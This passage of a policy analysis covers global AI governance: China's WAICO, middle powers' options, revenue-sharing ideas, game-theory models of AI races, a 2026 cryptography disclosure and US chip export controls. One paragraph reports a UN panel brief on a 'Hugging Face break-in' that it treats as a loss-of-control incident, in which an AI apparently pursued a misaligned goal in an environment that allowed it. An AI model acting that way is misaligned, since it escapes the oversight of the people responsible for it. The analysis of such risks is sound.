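WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Its founders want it to train people in developing countries, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists harmonising technical standards as a goal. This could matter more than the training, because a country that has adopted Chinese standards will find Chinese systems easier to buy. SESEC leaves open whether members will get real pluralism or just Chinese standards.

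China's material offer is modest so far. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years. If all of them went to the 37 members other than China, each would get about 27 a year. Researchers at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, say little is known about WAICO's funding and call China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful".

WAICO also complicates the programme's commitment to the UN. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing, and the founding agreement follows the UN Charter. But China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape the rules outside the UN system. China is WAICO's founder and host, whereas it has only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly.

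Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's diplomacy would win little support without China's AI models. Just before the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones and cost much less to run. Such a model may attract a finance minister more than any statement of principle. The offer might not last, though, because Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. If downloads were stopped, countries could keep using the versions they had, but they would fall behind as newer ones came out. Chatham House also observes that when China calls for AI to stay under human control, it effectively means control by Communist Party bodies.

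### What other countries want

Guterres told the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). These countries want more than a say in governance, and their priorities differ. Canada and the Netherlands can hope to help build advanced systems, while Laos and Zambia mainly need affordable ones and people who know how to use them.

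A memo published by Uppsala University (2026) describes two unattractive options for mid-sized economies. They can adopt foreign frontier AI and accept that the states controlling it may restrict the service or hold back its best capabilities. Or they can limit their use of AI and risk falling irreversibly behind, economically and militarily. The limited release of Mythos Preview shows that the first danger is real. Anthropic had good reason to give the model only to selected partners, but a country with none of those partners couldn't use it to find flaws in its own networks.

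### Why the profits collect in a few places

Dafoe's point about a natural global oligopoly is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a model and then $20 a year on serving each customer. Its first-year cost per customer is $1,020 if it has 10 million customers, but $30 if it has a billion. A newcomer with a small market can't charge $30 without enormous losses.

An AI company's profits go to its shareholders, and the tax on those profits goes mostly to the company's home country or to wherever it books its income. Under long-standing tax rules, a country can usually tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or a factory. An AI company can serve millions of people in a country without employing anyone there.

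The effect on the importing country depends on what happens to its workers. Suppose a country's firms pay 100 million a year for clerical work, then switch to a foreign AI service that does the same work for 40 million. The country taxes profits at 20% and wages at 25%, and the firms are locally owned and keep the savings. The table compares a year in which none of the displaced workers finds another job with one in which they find jobs paying 60 million in total.

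| Change per year, in millions | No new jobs | New jobs paying 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' profits before tax | +60 | +60 |
| Wages before tax | −100 | −40 |
| National income | −40 | +20 |
| Tax on profits | +12 | +12 |
| Tax on wages | −25 | −10 |
| Total tax revenue | −13 | +2 |

The country as a whole gains if the displaced workers' new earnings exceed what it pays the foreign supplier. Even then, the workers in the second column are 40 million worse off before tax, and the government has only 2 million in extra revenue to help them. The gain also depends on the price of the service. If competition from open-weight models cut the price to 10 million, national income in the second column would rise by 50 million instead of 20 million. If the supplier raised it to 70 million after the firms had laid off their staff, the country would lose 10 million.

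A country that sells clerical work abroad, as India and the Philippines do, is in a worse position. Its foreign clients keep the savings, so it loses the wages and gets no extra profits to tax.

Despite this arithmetic, AI may not make importing countries poorer. Many workers displaced by earlier technologies later found better jobs, and cheap AI could bring a poor country medical advice or teaching that it couldn't otherwise afford. The case for sharing revenue depends on AI replacing labour faster than new work appears, and on a few companies keeping enough market power to charge well above their costs. Strong competition would weaken that case, because most of the gains would then go to users, wherever they live.

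### Ways to share the gains

The most direct remedy is to tax AI companies where their users are. A tax on revenue is simple to collect, but it raises little. A 3% levy on the 40 million in the example would bring in 1.2 million, less than a tenth of the shortfall in the first column, and the supplier might pass it on to customers. To raise more, governments would need a share of the suppliers' profits, which would require the cooperation of the countries where those companies are based. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a plan to let governments tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals where their customers are, but the treaty stalled, largely because it could not take effect without the United States. Countries that act alone face retaliation. Canada dropped its 3% digital services tax in June 2025, days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

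AI companies could also promise to share extraordinary profits before they earn them. Researchers at Oxford proposed such a "windfall clause" in 2020. A company might, for instance, pledge a tenth of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is more than $100 trillion, so the pledge would apply only to profits above $1 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever made. A company can therefore sign at little expected cost, but a poor country can't plan its budget around the money. Workers could lose their jobs to AI long before any company reached the threshold. Someone would also have to decide who receives the money, and a government that wanted it for its own citizens could tax it first.

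Political support for such ideas is still vague. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) calls for "benefit-sharing mechanisms" to calm the AI arms race. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that the assembly that produced the declaration ended with its organisers admitting that the appeal needed urgent follow-up.

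A third remedy is the bargain that Aschenbrenner modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries get the benefits of AI in return for accepting safety rules. The recipients have reason to be wary, because they would give up the chance to build their own superintelligence in exchange for a service that the provider could later restrict. India refused to join the nuclear treaty because it thought the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states was unfair, and went on to build a bomb. Countries also have less reason to accept safety conditions for an American model if they can download a Chinese one that is only slightly worse and has no such conditions.

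Countries can also try to build their own AI. The Uppsala memo recommends that mid-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models. Canada and Finland made a small start in April 2026, when their leaders agreed to expand computing capacity and explore working together on frontier models, according to the AI Governance Tracker. A joint project would give its members some protection against being cut off from foreign AI. But they would have to compete with far larger American spending and agree on who pays, where the data centres go and who runs them. For most poor countries, a national programme can at best adapt other people's models to local languages and needs.

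### How much leverage they have

A few middle powers supply things the chip industry cannot get elsewhere. Most countries lack that advantage, but they can restrict access to their customers. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, calls on every country to shut out AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. His proposal does not assume a treaty. In November 2026 Australia was planning six safety duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate there, according to EconoTimes, but had set no date for the legislation. A single market of Australia's size may not change how a company trains its models. The European Union's might, but a government that excludes the best models also makes its own firms less competitive.

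Some countries may have more influence as go-betweens. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls them "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with technical ability and enough freedom to deal with both Washington and Beijing. Tran argues that because even developers can't fully explain how their models work, regulators have to rely on audits and certificates, much as drug regulators approve medicines on trial evidence without understanding every mechanism. The United States and China also can't reliably check each other's AI capabilities or promises, so a country whose inspectors both of them trusted could help by doing the checking.

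Tran compares South Korea, Singapore and India, and finds that a country can delay commitments to keep its access to both great powers, align with one of them on some issues but not others, or act as an intermediary between different systems of rules. The three cases illustrate how acting as an intermediary might work, but are too few to show how often it succeeds. This strategy also depends on the great powers wanting an intermediary. For example, a certificate from Singapore would be of little use to a president who didn't want an agreement.

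Several governments act in line with the first strategy. At WAICO's launch in July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said the organization could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Two months later he signed a separate appeal, led by Finland and Norway, for UN members to explore creating an international institution of their own. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa, both WAICO members, signed it too.

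Data on scientific research give a rough picture of which countries are close to each other. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. Raw counts of joint papers can mislead, because large countries collaborate a lot with everyone. In 2021 Tunisian researchers wrote 52 papers with French colleagues, almost 15% of Tunisia's collaborations, while Italian researchers wrote 198, only about 5% of Italy's. The study therefore compares each pair of countries with a randomised network in which countries have about as many partners and joint papers as they really do. It counts a tie as significant if the real number of joint papers is more than two standard deviations above the number in the randomised network.

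By that measure, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries in 2017–21 and China with only 17, many of them neighbours or old partners such as Pakistan. The two powers had no significant tie with each other. But the trend favoured China. Among the 30 countries that publish the most AI research, India, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Poland moved towards China and away from the United States, while Britain and Germany did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both.

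All three of Tran's swing states are in the last group, so they may be less evenly placed than the name suggests. But India still had a significant tie with the United States, and a trend in research papers doesn't show a political alliance. The papers also end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the main American restrictions on chip sales to China. The study also found that the largest European producers of AI research collaborate significantly with smaller neighbours but not with one another, which is more discouraging for the Uppsala plan.

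### The United Nations in 2026

The UN has two new bodies for AI, and neither can make binding rules. One is a scientific panel, established by the General Assembly in August 2025, of 40 independent experts from all regions. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, the week before the first Dialogue was due to meet in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about AI is clear.

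The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on a single topic, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September, about the Hugging Face break-in. In it, co-chair Yoshua Bengio explains that researchers had long expected loss of control to require three things: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the incident. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it said the uncertainty was not evidence that AI agents would stay controllable. Most countries have no AI company or testing institute of their own, so a panel like this gives them advice that is independent of the US and Chinese governments and the AI industry.

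The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release models, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They also say that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, but they don't mention sharing revenue. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were not on the list.

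The next day, in his farewell address to the General Assembly, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland also pressed for stronger controls, according to Aguirre's organisation, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. The company heads were more willing to accept international standards than Trump, whose country is home to most of the leading AI companies.

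### Would wider participation do more harm than good?

Critics of a wider process say it would take too long. If each government had an independent 95% chance of accepting a treaty, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 90% with two governments but only about 36% with 20. AI improves every few months, so a treaty that took ten years to negotiate might regulate systems that nobody used any more.

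But a treaty can start with a few countries and give others reasons to join. About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and in 1990 its members agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. China and India joined soon afterwards, and eventually every UN member did. Tran thinks AI is harder to govern, because it is opaque, changes quickly and belongs largely to private companies. Giving up a refrigerant was also easier than giving up a possible military advantage. Still, combining trade restrictions with funding is a better model for a cap on training runs than a vote of 193 states. The United States and China could agree on the level of the cap first. They would then need other countries to join so that developers couldn't move their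 data centres to a state outside the agreement.

The other worry is that sharing AI would spread dangerous capabilities. The risk depends largely on what governments share. If a country uses a model through a service that the developer runs, the developer can refuse dangerous requests and cut off people who misuse it. If the country downloads the model's weights, it no longer needs the developer's permission, but anyone with a copy can try to remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights. The safer kind of access therefore leaves countries dependent on the developer, which many of them want to avoid. The September appeal is for access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, which avoids part of this conflict. WAICO's support for open-source AI would give countries more independence but increase the risk of misuse.

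A frontier project run by middle powers would raise the risk in another way, by adding one more developer to the race. Its sponsors could reduce that risk by accepting the same cap as everyone else, but they would then be less likely to catch up.

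## Does racing pay?

Most of the five camps would agree that a country should race if racing is fairly safe and a rival's victory would be terrible, and should hold back if racing would probably end in catastrophe. They disagree about which of these situations describes AI.

### One game with different numbers

Suppose that a country gives its own victory in the race a value of 1 and a catastrophe, such as a superintelligence that nobody can control, a value of 0. It values a rival's victory at b and mutual restraint at r. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is p. If only one races, the chance is q, which is probably lower because a country racing alone can afford some caution. Evenly matched rivals each have a 50% chance of winning, so the country can expect:

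- r if both hold back
- 1 − q if it races alone
- (1 − q)b if it holds back while its rival races
- (1 − p)(1 + b)/2 if both race

The table sets r at 0.7, which makes mutual restraint somewhat worse than winning, and varies the other numbers.

| A country's own payoff | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower danger, hated rival (b = 0.2, p = 0.3, q = 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
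| High danger, hated rival (b = 0.2, p = 0.6, q = 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| High danger, tolerable rival (b = 0.6, p = 0.6, q = 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (0.9 rather than 0.7) or races (0.42 rather than 0.18), so both race and get 0.42, although both would prefer the 0.7 they would get by holding back. The middle row is a stag hunt, because a country does better by racing only if its rival races too. In the bottom row, a country does better by holding back even if its rival races, because a chance of winning isn't worth the extra danger.

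Whether a country would race alone depends on q and r, not on how much it hates its rival. With r at 0.7, racing alone is attractive only if q is below 30%. Hatred matters once the rival has started racing. At the danger levels in the lower two rows, joining the race is worthwhile only if b is below 0.5.

In a stag hunt, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. With the middle row's numbers, the threshold is 55%. If q were 0.32 instead of 0.4, it would be 84%. A government that becomes slightly more confident about racing alone may therefore want much stronger evidence that its rival is complying.

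### Who believes which numbers

Aschenbrenner's argument fits the top row. He predicts that a dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently, which makes b very low. He also claims that a lead gives time for safety, which implies that q is much lower than p. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* finds the same structure in the common argument that "they" will build AGI if "we" don't.

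Katzke and Futerman would raise q, which puts them in the middle row, because they think a system that could defeat a superpower would endanger its owner even if nobody else were racing. People who think adoption matters more than invention would raise b, since a country could lose the race and still use AI throughout its economy. If they also think the danger is high, they belong in the bottom row and should want the United States to hold back even if China doesn't.

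Supporters of mutual deterrence could accept every number in the top row and still expect restraint. Suppose sabotage works half the time, and when it works it brings the leader back level with its rival, so that each can expect 0.42. Racing alone is then worth 0.66 instead of 0.9. That is less than the 0.7 from mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. This calculation ignores the chance that sabotage starts a war, which would make racing even less attractive but would also be a drawback of deterrence.

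Most countries in the fifth camp cannot win the race. They get something like b whoever wins, so a race between others adds danger and brings them little benefit.

The dispute over whether China is racing matters most in the middle row, because the United States would race in the top row and hold back in the bottom row whatever China does. Evidence of Chinese restraint isn't enough to persuade someone who thinks the danger is low that the United States shouldn't race.

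Real governments may also disagree about the numbers. If Washington believes the top row, it will race. If Beijing believes the middle row and expects Washington to race, Beijing will race too, because 0.24 is better than 0.12. One confident government can therefore start a race that the other considers very likely to end in catastrophe. The model treats each country as a single player that chooses once, whereas companies make many of the decisions and a government can slow down a little without stopping. It also assumes that no outcome is worse than catastrophe, but anyone who would rather risk human extinction than live under a rival's rule would give b a negative value.

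### Skill, enmity and information

The danger of a race depends partly on how much safety the racers give up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins.

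The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster and everyone gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − e (b in the earlier table), where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Each team reduces its safety until the better chance of winning no longer outweighs the extra risk. When no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, a small cut in safety from level s raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time with n equal teams. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or full safety if the formula gives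 more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
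| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams. It is also safer when skill counts for more, because teams then gain less by cutting corners. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill counts for a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

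Surprisingly, the race in this model is more dangerous when every team knows where it stands. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. Companies that publish test scores with every new AI model are much closer to full information than to complete ignorance.

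The model supports the claim that a lead gives the leader more time, because a bigger lead always makes the leader safer. But the leader in the model can use its lead only for safety, while the American government may prefer to use one for dominance. The result about information doesn't necessarily count against inspections, because it concerns what teams know about each other's ability, and inspectors could in principle check whether a country is keeping an agreement without revealing how good its models are. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder trust.

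### How long the race lasts

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND (2025), compares the danger with the prize more directly. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI, an outcome worth A to that country and B to the other. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents risks such as misuse, loss of control and war.

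Suppose being first is worth A, being second is worth B, and the slower country has a probability x of being first. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), because it is more likely to be first, but the danger harms each country by an amount c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a coordination game like a stag hunt. For example, if A is 10, B is 4 and x is 20%, the gain is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8, and mutual restraint can last if c is more than 1.8.

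In this model a country should always accelerate if its rival does. Both countries incur c as soon as one of them accelerates, so the second loses nothing more by accelerating too. The bottom row of the earlier table can't occur, because it depends on a second racer adding to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer could add to the danger, and that this would change the game. The assumption that it doesn't is important for any government deciding whether to match a rival's acceleration.

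They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn something from AI until it does. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. In the same example with a danger cost of 1, accelerating alone is worth an extra 0.8 in the round when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country will hold back only if doing so earns it at least 0.09 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it needs at least 0.8 more. This condition is hard to meet, because a company that releases better models sooner usually earns more.

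Two countries could instead agree to hold back, on the understanding that if either accelerates, both will accelerate for good. This threat can deter cheating even when cheating would bring a short-term gain, as long as both countries benefit more from joint restraint than from joint racing and AGI is likely to be some way off. Each side must also be able to notice when the other cheats. The threat weakens as AGI approaches because less time remains to punish cheating. Governments that wait for clearer evidence of danger may therefore find restraint harder to enforce, although the evidence would also make them more willing to try.

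Abraham and colleagues cite other models, by Emery-Xu, Trager and others, in which changing the cost of computing power or what each side knows can promote cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that build up over time and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. None of these models can establish how much winning the race would be worth.

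### Would a lead defeat nuclear deterrence?

The winner of the race would gain most if superintelligence let it disarm a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner thinks it might, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that countermeasures would probably prevent this.

Arithmetic helps to explain such doubts. If a country has 600 nuclear warheads and a rival destroys 99% of them in a surprise attack, six are left. If the attacker's defences have a 90% chance of stopping each of those, there is still a 47% chance that at least one gets through. To bring that down to 1%, the defences would have to stop about 99.8% of incoming warheads. The attacker could never test the whole system in realistic conditions, and its rival could keep adding decoys, warheads and new ways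 to deliver them.

A lead in AI also takes time to turn into weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon among the sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A country that invents a better interceptor still has to build thousands of them, probably in view of its rival's satellites. Other sceptics think spies would soon copy the leader's advantage. AI might even make some nuclear forces harder to destroy.

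Fearon also asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that people "cannot currently conceive of". Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They quote a comparison of people speculating about superintelligence to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it doesn't help a government much in choosing a policy, because it applies equally to the hope that the leader could control such a system.

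A lead of several months therefore seems very unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence. A lead of several years during an intelligence explosion might, but nobody has evidence either way. If deterrence holds, the loser of a race keeps its independence, and b is higher than Aschenbrenner's argument implies. Even then, joining a race can be the better choice. If b rises to 0.6 in the top row of the first table, a country gets 0.56 by joining a rival's race and 0.54 by staying out. The difference is so small that slightly more danger would make staying out better.

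Rendall and colleagues note that even if a disarming strike were impossible, fear of one might make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

### Attack and defence as AI improves

In conflicts short of nuclear war, the value of a lead in AI depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, which may change as AI improves. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more in some kinds of conflict, including cyberattacks, the extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

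Software flaws show why. Suppose the attacker and the defender use equally good tools, so each has the same chance of finding any given flaw, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker can use 9% of them (0.1 × 0.9). If each finds half, the share rises to 25%. If each finds 90%, it falls back to 9%.

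On this reasoning, a country with a modest lead in finding flaws might be most dangerous for a limited period, before defenders catch up. This result depends on defenders fixing flaws quickly, which many hospitals and power companies don't do. It also may not apply to biology. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite fear that AI will help attackers design new biological weapons, and defenders can't protect people against such weapons as quickly as they can patch software.

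### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Recent discoveries give some idea of what a short lead is worth. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that while testing unreleased models in recent months, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers.

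The secrecy was new. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two attacks, but neither affected any system in use, as the December findings do. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels and considers it new and valid. Close allies thus heard of it through intelligence agencies, while most other governments presumably heard when the public did.

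A secret way to break encryption could be very valuable to a spy agency. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). A country that learned to break a widely used encryption method just a few months before its rivals could read many years of intercepted messages. Changing the encryption now would not protect messages already collected.

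The advantage in reading current messages would last only until the target changed its encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing theirs in the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. If a rival discovered the same weaknesses in the middle of 2027, it would have up to three and a half years to exploit British systems that changed only at the deadline. How slowly the defender changes could matter more than how long the attacker's lead lasts. Martin reports, however, that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

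Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, which suggests that a capable rival might not need long to do the same. The joint statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". If the best Chinese models are about half a year behind, Chinese researchers might find these weaknesses in 2027, though that also depends on how much computing power they devote to the search.

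VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told American officials about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration reportedly asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

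This suggests that an American government is willing to slow at least one line of AI research when it sees a specific danger to national security. The companies' statement gives the usual reply, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause would still have reduced what a thief could steal, but defenders could not have prepared for weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

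Officials also chose to warn the public. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The warning gave China and every other government a reason to replace their own encryption. The United States may still have used the weaknesses for spying, and outsiders wouldn't know. But it gave up some of the weaknesses' value as a weapon in order to protect its own networks.

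So far, the discovery fits Anthropic's idea of a contest with no finish line better than Aschenbrenner's idea of a decisive advantage. It might let one country read another's secrets, but nothing that either company or government has disclosed suggests it could disarm a nuclear power. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official who said that nobody was draining bank accounts and people didn't need to hoard food. If most leads produce advantages of this kind, the gap between finishing first and second is smaller than supporters of a race to superintelligence assume. In the RAND model, halving that gap also halves the danger needed to make mutual restraint stable, from 1.8 to 0.9 in the example above.

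## Can export controls keep a lead?

The United States relies mainly on chips to stay ahead in AI. Since 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls depend on chokepoints in the supply chain, so they can work only until China replaces the suppliers.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its strongest Chinese rival is Huawei. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's best, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Huawei plans large improvements, but Nvidia is improving too, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay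 about four years behind until 2030.

Chip factories use light to print a design onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until 2019. ASML has never delivered one of these machines to China, and Somala and Bye think Chinese versions probably won't arrive until after 2030. In the meantime, Chinese factories print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older deep ultraviolet machines, and each extra exposure adds cost and defects.

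TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, while Huawei depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC without better lithography machines, so catching up will take at least as long as getting those machines. The gap may widen before then. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack two layers of circuitry in 2028 and Huawei only in 2030, which would turn Nvidia's twofold advantage in density into a fourfold one.

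An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. In 2025 China's main memory maker, CXMT, was still preparing to mass-produce a type that SK Hynix had been shipping since 2022, so China is perhaps three or four years behind.

China depends least on foreign suppliers for the data centre itself. It is adding electricity so fast that power could help it narrow the gap with the US, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). American companies are building data centres faster for now, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly constrain them.

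But electricity is of little use without chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI counted the cooling units visible in satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and then how many chips they held. The site probably has the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, but the figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. It is one of China's largest AI data centres, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much.

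Nvidia and Micron are American, but ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung are not. The United States restricts the foreign companies' exports partly through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. It also needs help from allied governments, as it did when Europe cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT.

### How the rules changed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just below the limits. In October 2023 the bureau tightened the limits to catch those chips, and extended the controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In December 2024 it added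 more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which would have sorted all countries into tiers and required licences for chip exports to most of them. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The administration then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but much better than anything Huawei makes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January, with licence applications reviewed case by case instead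 of presumptively refused. Under its conditions, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and the buyer must keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

Those conditions still allow large sales. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could buy 500,000. Huawei's newest chip is about half as fast as an H200, so those 500,000 chips would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026. But *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have been avoiding American chips even where licences exist.

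In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the changes, gives these as the main ones in force since 19 November:

- Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with "significant" computing power.
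- They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. This is meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC or Samsung.
- Most of the diffusion rule is formally repealed.

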